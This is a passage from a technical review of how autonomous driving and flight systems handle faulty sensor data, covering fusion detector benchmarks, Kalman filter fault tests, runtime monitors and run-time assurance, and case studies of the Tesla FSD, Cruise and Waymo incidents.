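| BEVFusion | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
| MetaBEV | 62.5 | 57.8 | 25.9 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| UniBEV's lidar half, trained alone | – | 57.8 | – |
| UniBEV's camera half, trained alone | – | – | 36.9 |

All three fusion detectors still found objects without lidar, unlike those that Yu and colleagues tested. UniBEV did much better than BEVFusion with cameras alone, although both were trained with dropout, so the network's design matters as well as its training.

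With lidar alone, UniBEV was as good as a detector built for lidar. With cameras alone, it scored 1.9 points lower than its own camera half and 5.9 points lower than BEVFormer, a specialised camera detector. A car might therefore do slightly better if it loaded a separate camera-only network when its lidar failed, but it would have to store that network and switch to it in time.

It is less clear how much dropout lowers accuracy when all sensors work, because all the fusion detectors in this comparison trained with it. To measure the effect, developers would need to train the same detector with and without dropout. BEVFusion's 58.7 is 10 points below the score that Hao and colleagues give for a BEVFusion detector, but Wang and colleagues also lowered their scores by leaving out data augmentation, a standard way of adding variety to training data. They warn that averaging can dilute a reliable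 sensor's data with data from a less reliable one.

Modality dropout trains a network to handle a missing sensor, but not a lidar that sends an old scan or measures every distance 2 metres too long. UniBEV also needs information about which sensors are working, so it depends on fault detection, which the next section covers.

### Faults in complete driving systems

A detector is only one part of a driving system. Software that tracks objects over time may compensate for a brief fault, and cautious planning may leave enough room to respond to a late detection. Researchers therefore also run driving tests with faults injected into the complete system.

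In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, including a cracked lens, ice, a shifted mount and interference from another car's lidar. They mostly injected one fault at a time, but they combined faults that share a cause, such as strong light.

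For each fault, the researchers generated 100 traffic scenarios and ran each one without the fault first. They repeated a scenario with several versions of the fault only if Apollo had driven safely, which excluded scenarios it would have failed anyway. Earlier tests with camera faults had not excluded such scenarios. A search program kept the versions of the fault that brought the car closest to a collision or pushed it furthest from its fault-free path, altered them slightly and tried again.

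The search found faults that made Apollo violate safety rules. Tian and colleagues then repeated experiments on a real vehicle running Apollo and reproduced more than 60% of the violations. This is some of the best evidence that simulated faults can reveal real weaknesses, though the remaining violations did not recur.

The search looks for the most harmful version of each fault, so it cannot show how often an ordinary fault would cause an accident. Violations include collisions and running red lights, but also failing to reach a destination that the car reached without the fault. Pulling over safely after losing lidar can therefore count as a violation.

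### A driving test with damaged images and scans

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining sensor data in the CARLA simulator. They trained networks to predict the car's path from a front camera and a lidar, then tested them on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. For each route they randomly chose a fault, such as mud on the lens, motion blur or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view, and applied it to every frame.

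Their own system, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each part of the input is. During training, the software that damages an image also records how badly it has damaged each pixel, and the network learns to predict this damage from the image. If the predicted unreliability of a region is $V$, the region's features get the weight

$$A = e^{-\eta V}$$

where $\eta$ is a number learned in training. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weight falls from 0.61 to 0.08 as $V$ rises from 1 to 5. The system can therefore discount a muddy patch and still use the rest of the image. A separate weight shifts reliance from one whole sensor to the other.

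The table shows CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences.

| System | Camera faulty | Lidar faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Faulty sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Fixed equal weights did worst in every case, as the distance example suggests. Adding a working lidar to a faulty camera gave no better result than using the faulty camera alone. TransFuser's weights depend on the content of the features, but it doesn't measure whether the sensor is working properly. It still did much better than fixed weights, and VG-SAF did better than TransFuser.

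VG-SAF's lead over TransFuser is less certain than it looks from the averages. Each score comes from three runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points, and the lead was between 8.5 and 13.7 points. VG-SAF led in all three cases, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Tao and colleagues say that all the systems used the same training data, but they don't say whether the other systems were also trained with the simulated faults. If they were not, some of VG-SAF's lead may come from that training.

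Tao and colleagues give no scores without faults, so the results do not show how much the faults reduce performance, or whether VG-SAF lowers performance when its sensors are healthy. They also did not test a lidar-only system with a healthy lidar in the camera-fault case. Such a system cannot see traffic lights, but testing one would show whether careful weighting is better than ignoring the faulty camera.

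Some faults also made the reliability estimates inaccurate. The estimates hardly changed when the image's colours shifted. When both the lidar and the camera were damaged, VG-SAF still moved weight from the lidar to the camera, because its estimates react more strongly to lidar faults. When the signal was lost completely, VG-SAF could no longer identify which parts of the input were usable. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal of sensor health or a simpler control mode for emergencies.

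### Faulty readings in flight

Learned flight controllers also react very differently to different faults. For instance, El Hariry and colleagues tested a bank-angle policy in simulation, and on one aircraft it tolerated noise but not an 80-millisecond delay.

A constant bias usually disrupts control less than a delay does, but it is harder to notice. If a height sensor reads 2 metres too high, an aircraft that is supposed to fly at 50 metres settles at 48 while the sensor reads 50. Near the ground, a 2-metre error could cause a crash. Results for noise and delay do not show how a policy would respond to a constant bias or a frozen reading.

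Software between the sensors and the policy can change one kind of fault into another. The Delft racing drone's control network received a position estimate instead of images. When the images stopped, the software kept updating the estimate from the motion sensors. The estimate gradually drifted, so the network received a growing bias instead of a gap. The fixed-wing interceptor's filter handled gaps similarly, and its developers trained the policy with simulated dropouts.

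### From fault scores to crashes

Researchers create most of these faults artificially by taking clean data and deleting points, blurring images or repeating old frames. According to Possenti and colleagues, public recordings of difficult driving conditions mainly cover weather, so there are few real examples of failing hardware, bad calibration or software faults. They have released 94 programs that add simulated versions of such faults to camera, lidar and radar data.

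Researchers also choose how severe and how common each fault is in their tests. Hao and colleagues give every fault the same weight in their average. Yu and colleagues applied faults to every scene, though they note that such cases are rare on real roads. A low average score may therefore come from faults that a particular car will almost never have.

A lower detection score does not necessarily mean more crashes, because the nuScenes scores count objects on all sides of the car. Missing several parked cars behind it may not affect the drive, while missing one pedestrian ahead could be fatal but barely change the score.

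*CARE* (2026) reports a CARLA test that shows this difference, although the test restricts the lidar to 10% of its usual measurements instead of simulating a fault. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Methods that used the camera to help aim the lidar detected the pedestrian at about 15 metres, and the car braked in every run. A method that relied on earlier detections found the pedestrian at 11.9 metres, and the car braked in only three of five runs. The car still passed 4 metres from the pedestrian, and no run ended in a collision. With a faster car or a different path, the same delay might have caused one.

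Driving scores can mislead too. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that when a robot or car cannot reach its goal, measures based on reaching it do not distinguish a correct stop from a failure. If a car loses its lidar and pulls over 300 metres into a 1.5-kilometre route, its CARLA driving score cannot exceed 20 out of 100, even if stopping was the safest choice.

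## Can a system notice bad sensor data and respond safely?

A system can usually notice a reading that jumps, disappears or contradicts its other sensors. It has more trouble noticing an error that grows slowly or affects every sensor in the same way. After noticing a fault, the system also needs a safe way to respond, and a car has more options than an aircraft.

### Comparing each reading with a prediction

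Many aircraft and vehicles already use a Kalman filter to compute their state estimate, and the filter provides a simple test for bad data. Before a reading arrives, the filter predicts it from the previous estimate and a model of motion. It then compares the squared difference between reading and prediction with the variance it expects:

$$d = \frac{(z-\hat z)^2}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2+\sigma_{\text{sens}}^2}$$

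Here $z$ is the reading, $\hat z$ is the prediction, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the typical errors of the prediction and the sensor. If the filter predicts a range of 100 metres, the sensor reads 112 metres, and the combined standard deviation is 4 metres, then $d = 12^2/4^2 = 9$. When the model is correct and the sensor is working, $d$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a filter with a 95% threshold rejects this reading.

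The same threshold also rejects one good reading in 20, or one every two seconds at ten readings a second. Skipping one reading does little harm, but shutting down the sensor would do more. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) therefore declares a fault only after several suspicious readings in a row. If the errors are independent, three good readings in a row fail the test only about once every 14 minutes.

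A higher threshold also reduces false alarms, but it can leave more faults undetected. In *Variable Gain Robust Estimation Algorithm Based on Quality Evaluation of Measurement Information*, Gao, Zhao and Zhu (2026) simulated satellite-navigation faults on a drone and tried thresholds from 2 to 3.5 standard deviations on a similar test. As the threshold rose, false alarms fell, but more faults were missed and the rest took longer to detect, and the team chose a threshold of 3 standard deviations.

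The test can also work on real failures. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) describes a flight recording in which a running average of the prediction errors stayed negligible until a sensor failed. But the test assumes the prediction is right. Navigation software usually predicts position from accelerometers and gyroscopes, and *The Influence of Satellite Configuration and Fault Duration Time* notes that engineers often treat these as completely reliable. If an accelerometer exceeds its limit, as on the Delft racing drone, the prediction is wrong and the filter can reject a healthy sensor's readings.

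### How a slow drift passes the test

Suppose the true range stays at 100 metres, but the sensor's reading rises by 1 metre at every step. The filter moves its estimate halfway towards each reading it accepts. Leaving out random noise, the first steps look like this:

| Step | Prediction | Reading | $d$ | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 101 | 0.06 | 100.5 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 102 | 0.14 | 101.3 |
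| 3 | 101.3 | 103 | 0.19 | 102.1 |
| 30 | 128.0 | 130 | 0.25 | 129.0 |

The difference between reading and prediction never exceeds 2 metres, so $d$ never exceeds 0.25. After 30 steps the estimate is 29 metres too high, and every reading has passed the check. A sudden jump of 30 metres would have given a $d$ of 56. A filter that also estimates speed can be even worse at detecting the drift, because it counts the drift as motion and starts to predict it.

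A system can detect a drift by averaging many differences, because the drift pushes them all in the same direction. In the example, the first 25 differences average about 1.9 metres, while noise alone would give an average with a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{25} = 0.8$ metres. The squared normalised error of the average is about 5.8, which exceeds the threshold, but by then the estimate is already 24 metres wrong. *Fault Detection and Exclusion for Tightly Coupled GNSS/INS System* describes an averaging test of this kind, which detects slowly growing satellite-navigation faults better than tests on single readings.

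*A switching Kalman filter approach to online mitigation and correction* (2024), which simulates a spacecraft's return to Earth, suggests that some sensor biases may still be too small to detect but large enough to matter. A filter can also estimate the bias as another unknown, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends. In the range example, that requires a second source of information, because one sensor's readings look the same whether the sensor is drifting or the target is moving away.

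Autopilots also need a rule for how long to favor a prediction over a conflicting sensor. According to *EKF Failsafe*, a page in the documentation for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, the filter ignores positions from the satellite receiver that differ too much from its prediction. If the conflict lasts about seven seconds, the filter usually resets its position to the receiver's. This makes sense after long inertial drift, but if the receiver is still wrong, the reset copies the receiver's error into the state estimate.

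### Redundancy and voting

A second sensor of the same kind can reveal a fault that the prediction test misses, and a third can show which one is faulty. If three altimeters read 500, 430 and 502 metres, the software can take the middle value, 500, and ignore the outlier. Extra sensors help only if the software compares them. A flight-control function on the original Boeing 737 MAX, covered in the next section, relied on one sensor at a time.

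Voting fails when several sensors share a cause of failure, such as fog or ice. If ice blocks two of an aircraft's three airspeed probes in the same way, the system rejects the reading from the healthy one. If ice blocks all three, they may give the same wrong speed and trigger no alarm.

Software can share faults too. Three copies of one neural network give the same wrong answer to the same image. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. PX4 can run several navigation filters at once, each with a different combination of sensors, and use the one whose data are most consistent. This protects against more faults than a single filter, but a consistent set of readings can still be wrong.

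### The dispute over different sensor types

Car makers disagree about whether to combine cameras with lidar and radar. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022.

One argument for using several types of sensor is that they fail independently. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said lidar can still detect what is ahead when a camera is "completely blinded" (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" in another Fortune interview that year. Dmitri Dolgov, a Waymo chief executive, makes a different argument in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He says the sensors are "not backups to each other" because each measures something the others measure poorly, and that the combined view is better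 even when they all work. He accepts that cameras alone may be enough to roughly match human drivers, but expects the safety of camera-only systems to stop improving before it is good enough for full autonomy.

Elon Musk objects to using lidar and radar alongside cameras because the sensors can contradict each other. In a 2025 post quoted by Futurism, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and argued that this ambiguity increases risk. He also said the ambiguity was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Futurism points out that Waymo was already testing them there, with an employee behind the wheel. According to Electrek (2025), Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar.

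The right design depends on whether a missed obstacle or a false alarm does more harm. Suppose a camera and a radar miss obstacles independently. The camera misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and causes one false alarm every 10,000 kilometres, while the radar misses 1 in 50 and causes ten false alarms over the same distance.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
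| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 1 in 50,000 | about 11 |
| Brake only if both do | about 1 in 48 | almost none |

Adding radar can make the car much safer or much less safe, depending on the rule for handling disagreements between the radar and the camera. A good system would also account for conditions, for instance by relying less on the camera in glare. Removing the radar ends the disagreements, but the camera still makes mistakes and the car has less evidence of them.

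Each additional type of sensor brings more parts to buy, mount, calibrate and synchronise, and adds its own faults. The argument for using only cameras is strongest where cost matters and a driver is ready to take over. A second type of sensor is easier to justify in a driverless car, because no driver is there to notice what the cameras miss.

Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. Comparing their crash rate with Waymo's would not show how much the sensors contributed, because the two companies also use different software and drive in different places.

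### Learned monitors

A prediction test works well for distance or height readings, but nobody can predict every pixel of a camera image. Developers therefore train software to detect when a perception network is likely to be wrong.

One approach is to estimate the network's uncertainty. Developers can train five networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If the outputs for the distance to a car are 49, 50, 50, 51 and 52 metres, the estimate is probably usable, but it probably isn't if they are 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90. However, networks trained on the same data can all miss the same pedestrian, and comparing their outputs won't reveal that error.

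A single network's confidence score can be even less informative. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a camera detector can find fewer objects in bad weather while its confidence scores stay the same. A missed object has no score, so a monitor can't detect the miss from the scores. The paper describes a decision rule that kept misses within a set limit in every kind of weather, but the rule produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image.

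Another approach looks for unfamiliar inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- A rule-based monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range for which the network was designed.
- An image monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training data.
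- A network monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections. It rejected detections whose values fell outside that range.

The team tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen. The network made an error on about 20% of the images, by a strict standard that also counted imprecise outlines as errors. The percentages below are calculated from the team's results.

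| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 77% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 52% | 39% |

The monitors caught mostly different errors, so combining them detected more of them but also raised more false alarms. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

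When the team damaged the images, the image monitor's performance depended heavily on the type of damage. With the mildest electronic noise, it caught every error by rejecting practically every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about one error in six. The monitor is an imperfect test for errors because it detects unfamiliar images, and the network can be right on those and wrong on familiar ones.

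*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better figures for a monitor that checks a network's behaviour against formal specifications. On a simulated vehicle, the monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that had produced no error message, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 98%. The paper calculates that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, or one run in 28. The specifications also cover only the failures their writers anticipated, and the paper attributes a missed failure to a gap in them.

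### Detecting a dirty or blocked camera

A blocked lens is easier to describe than a perception error, so developers can train a classifier to recognise it. *VALISENS* (2025) presents one that checks raw camera images for dirt, ice, fogging and permanent damage, and reports the type of fault to the fusion software. In the same project, an object detector's score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. Tesla's cars also have software for detecting poor visibility, which the next section covers.

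Published accuracy figures for such classifiers may be unreliable. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) identifies imprecise labels and data leakage in WoodScape, a dataset of soiled-camera images. Data leakage means information from the test images also appears in the training data, which can make a classifier look more accurate than it is.

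A tampering detector can also come to treat a blocked camera as normal. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) compares a camera's current image with a stored reference to detect tampering. When the reference was updated with every frame, it came to match the covered view and the alarm stopped, much as the drifting range sensor shifted the filter's estimate. Updating the reference only with clean images kept the alarm on. With a special correction, sudden changes in brightness still caused false alarms in 22% of test sequences, compared with 77% without it.

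### What to do after detecting a fault

The mildest response is to slow down. If a car can detect obstacles at distance $x$, it can stop in time only if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le x$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\tau$ is its reaction time and $a$ is its braking deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and 4 metres per second squared of braking on a wet road, a car that can detect obstacles at 100 metres can drive at up to 95 kilometres per hour. If fog reduces the distance to 40 metres, the limit is 58. The calculation helps only if the system knows how far it can still detect obstacles.

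A system can also correct the faulty perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a driving system in 54 CARLA scenarios. With perfect information, the car was safe in all of them, but with a learned perception module it was safe in only nine. The paper's method uses data on the module's past errors to work out which true states could have produced its current output, and corrects the output before it reaches the controller. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. In the other 12, the perception error was outside the range the data covered.

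A vehicle can also hand control to a person, but the person needs time to understand the situation. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who needs eight seconds travels more than 200 metres before taking control.

ArduPilot triggers a failsafe if two of its three error measures, for compass, position and velocity, stay above a threshold for one second. A multirotor drone in an automatic flight mode that needs satellite positioning then starts to land by default, though a pilot can still steer it or switch to manual control. In a real case from the documentation, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite readings and the drone switched to landing. Raising the threshold lets the drone fly farther off course before it reacts, but lowering it can make the drone land during an aggressive manoeuvre when nothing is wrong.

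### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance backs up a complex controller with a simple, carefully checked one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally controls the vehicle. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety boundary, and if so, a switch gives control to the backup. In Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, the backup rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

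The backup controller only has to keep the vehicle safe, not complete the mission, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify. The system must switch to the backup while it can still keep the vehicle safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, report that such a system kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults. They also point out that the complex controller can operate only where the backup is certain to recover, so they choose among several backups to enlarge that area.

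The design has a weakness if the boundary check uses the same bad data as the complex controller. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping formula shows that the backup must take over 12 metres from the wall. If the range finder overstates the distance by 5 metres, the backup takes over at 7 metres instead, and the drone hits the wall at 7 metres per second even though the backup brakes as designed.

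Engineers can move the boundary outwards to allow for sensor errors. For errors of up to 5 metres, the backup would take over at a reading of 17 metres. For errors of up to 50 metres, it would take over at 62 metres, so the drone could hardly fly near a building. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a suitably designed controller keeps its safety guarantee when the state estimate is slightly wrong. A failed sensor, however, can cause a much larger error. The review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a safety filter does not by itself check whether the state estimate is valid.

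A better solution is to give the monitor its own source of information. In Perception Simplex, a design by Bansal and colleagues, a conventional lidar program checks for obstacles that the learned perception system has missed. Engineers can prove that this program detects any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if $y \ge kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the program. With $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, for example, it detects a 1-metre obstacle at up to 80 metres and a half-metre obstacle at up to 30 metres. These distances determine the car's maximum safe speed.

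The program doesn't identify what the obstacle is, and its only response is a full stop, so it can brake unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues' newer design first has the learned system produce a safer plan and stops the car only if that plan also fails the check. The proof still assumes that the lidar program is working within its stated limits, and ice on the lidar could make that assumption false.

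*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways of protecting a learned policy from bad position data. In the simulation, about 65 delivery drones changed speed to stay 100 metres apart, while an adversary made nearby drones appear farther away than they were. Both methods calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings. One method used it to override unsafe commands and hardly reduced near-collisions. The other gave it to the policy as input, and near-collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per run.

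Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The override checked only the next second, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Correcting the input raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when the satellite data were good. The correction also requires a realistic limit on the position error and provides no formal guarantee.

### Why stopping is a poor fallback for an aircraft

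A car with bad sensor data can stop, which removes the risk from its own speed, though stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. Even the drones in Zongo and Wei's simulation could not fly slower than 7.5 metres per second, so they could not stop and wait for better data.

A multirotor drone can hover only until its battery runs out, and it needs a position estimate to stay in one place. Landing immediately limits how long it flies on bad data, but the ground below may be a road or a lake.

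An aeroplane that has lost its position can circle using only attitude, airspeed and height. But a wind of 10 metres per second moves the circle 600 metres every minute, and the aircraft eventually has to land. Landing requires accurate height and position near the ground, which may be the information it has lost. If a monitor rejects the camera's view of the runway, the aircraft can climb away and try again. If the cause is fog, the next approach may be no better, so the aircraft needs another way to find the runway or enough fuel to reach an airport with clear weather.

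## What do failures in service show?

In most of the failures below, the sensors still worked but supplied poor, late or incomplete data, and the software misread it or responded badly. None of the investigations found that simulation training was a cause.

| Case | Information from the sensors | What the software inferred | Where the main fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, nine crashes | camera images degraded by glare, fog or dust | often that the cameras could still see well enough | interpretation, then a late or missing warning |
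| Cruise, 2023 | signs of a person under the car | a collision from the side | interpretation, which led to the wrong response |
| Waymo, 2026 | an officer's signal, then a blocked view | a clear junction | handling of missing information |
| Ingenuity, flight 6 | good images with the wrong times | false errors in position and speed | link between camera and software |
| Ingenuity, flight 72 | images of almost featureless sand | the wrong sideways speed | too little information in the scene |
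| Boeing 737 MAX, two crashes | a false angle from one sensor | a nose pointing too high | sensor, then a response that trusted it |

Engineers wrote the control software for NASA's Ingenuity helicopter and the Boeing 737 MAX as conventional programs, not learned policies. Both cases are still useful for comparison because bad sensor data can mislead any kind of controller.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

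Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras while a human driver supervises. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether that software works.

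On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the visibility software the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the fatal one.

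In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have failed.

NHTSA describes the crashes together rather than individually. The car drove into glare, dust or similar conditions with FSD engaged, and its camera images got worse. The visibility software either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

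Glare can hide a car from a working camera, so nothing in this account suggests that the cameras were broken. The software misinterpreted the images, both by missing the vehicle ahead and by not detecting in time that the cameras' view was impaired. A timely warning might have let the driver react to the vehicle that the software had missed.

A late warning gives the driver almost no chance to stop in time. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car is 28 metres from the obstacle.

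The form of the warning may matter as well as its timing. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In 2024, Tesla had changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the changes affected drivers.

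### Tesla's update and its position

Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the visibility software "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update might not have prevented those three, because an earlier warning can still come too late. Tesla's analysis also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated software.

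In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla about several possible causes, though its questions are not findings. One possible cause is a shortage of suitable training data. The agency asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla had used to train and test two versions of its visibility software. Another is the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults, described in the previous section. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real problems.

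The agency also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it said appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Without the document's contents, its suggestive title adds little to the argument over camera-only sensing.

Tesla says in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make a car autonomous. Some of its other statements are much bolder. The letter quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement was accurate.

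According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Better processing can recover detail that earlier software discarded, but once a pixel reaches its maximum value, it gives the same reading for any brighter light. The method's benefit therefore depends partly on how often glare pushes pixels to that limit.

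Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's case. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the investigation, according to Transport Topics. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's earlier answers to the agency has no public version because the company requested confidentiality for all of it.

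Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the crash data and the material on "Radar Saves Us". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in October 2026, describes the investigation as ongoing.

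### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck and ran over her. It stopped, then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Exponent concluded that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision because it clears the lane, but this was a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and the car should have stayed where it was.

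The car's sensors detected the pedestrian before the impact, and one of its side cameras still had her legs in view afterwards. But the software stopped tracking her as a person once the car had hit her, so its model of the surroundings no longer included her when it selected the car's next action.

The failure therefore happened mainly because the car misinterpreted the collision, and its response made the consequences worse. Pulling over was a fallback manoeuvre, meant to make the car safe after something had gone wrong, but the car selected it because of the same misinterpretation. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after similar collisions.

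### A Waymo car that lost sight of an officer

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its driverless cars because of how they responded to people directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's filing, gives this sequence:

1. An officer at a junction signalled the car to stop, and it stopped.
2. Crossing traffic briefly blocked the car's view of the officer.
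3. The junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The car followed the signal at first, so its software had recognized it. Traffic then blocked its sensors' view of the officer and the other vehicle. This could have happened with every sensor working, and a more accurate camera in the same place would have been blocked too.

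The car needed to act on what it had detected a moment earlier. Memory helps when the situation changes slowly, as with the drone that uses an opening's stored position after its camera fails, and an officer's stop signal would probably still apply a few seconds later. A clear junction is little reason to think the signal has ended, because the officer may be holding traffic for a vehicle that the car can't detect. Waiting would have been the better choice, but a car can't wait forever, because the officer might leave while out of view.

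The published accounts do not explain whether the software failed to retain the signal, which would be a failure to keep track of the situation, or retained it but gave it too little weight, which would be a poor decision. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the officer was temporarily obstructed and gives 6 November as the date Waymo finished updating the cars. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

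Other Waymo recalls from the same year had different causes. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company recalled 3,791 vehicles in May after one of them failed to stop for a flooded road. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), explains that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane that it possibly couldn't cross and slow down without stopping. The fault was in the car's response, since its perception had worked.

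A recall in July concerned cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The wording does not make clear whether the fault lay in perception, planning or both. AutoSpies counts 11 more incidents in closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. These incidents led to a second recall in November, and Waymo stopped using motorways while it worked on a remedy.

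### Two flights of the Ingenuity helicopter

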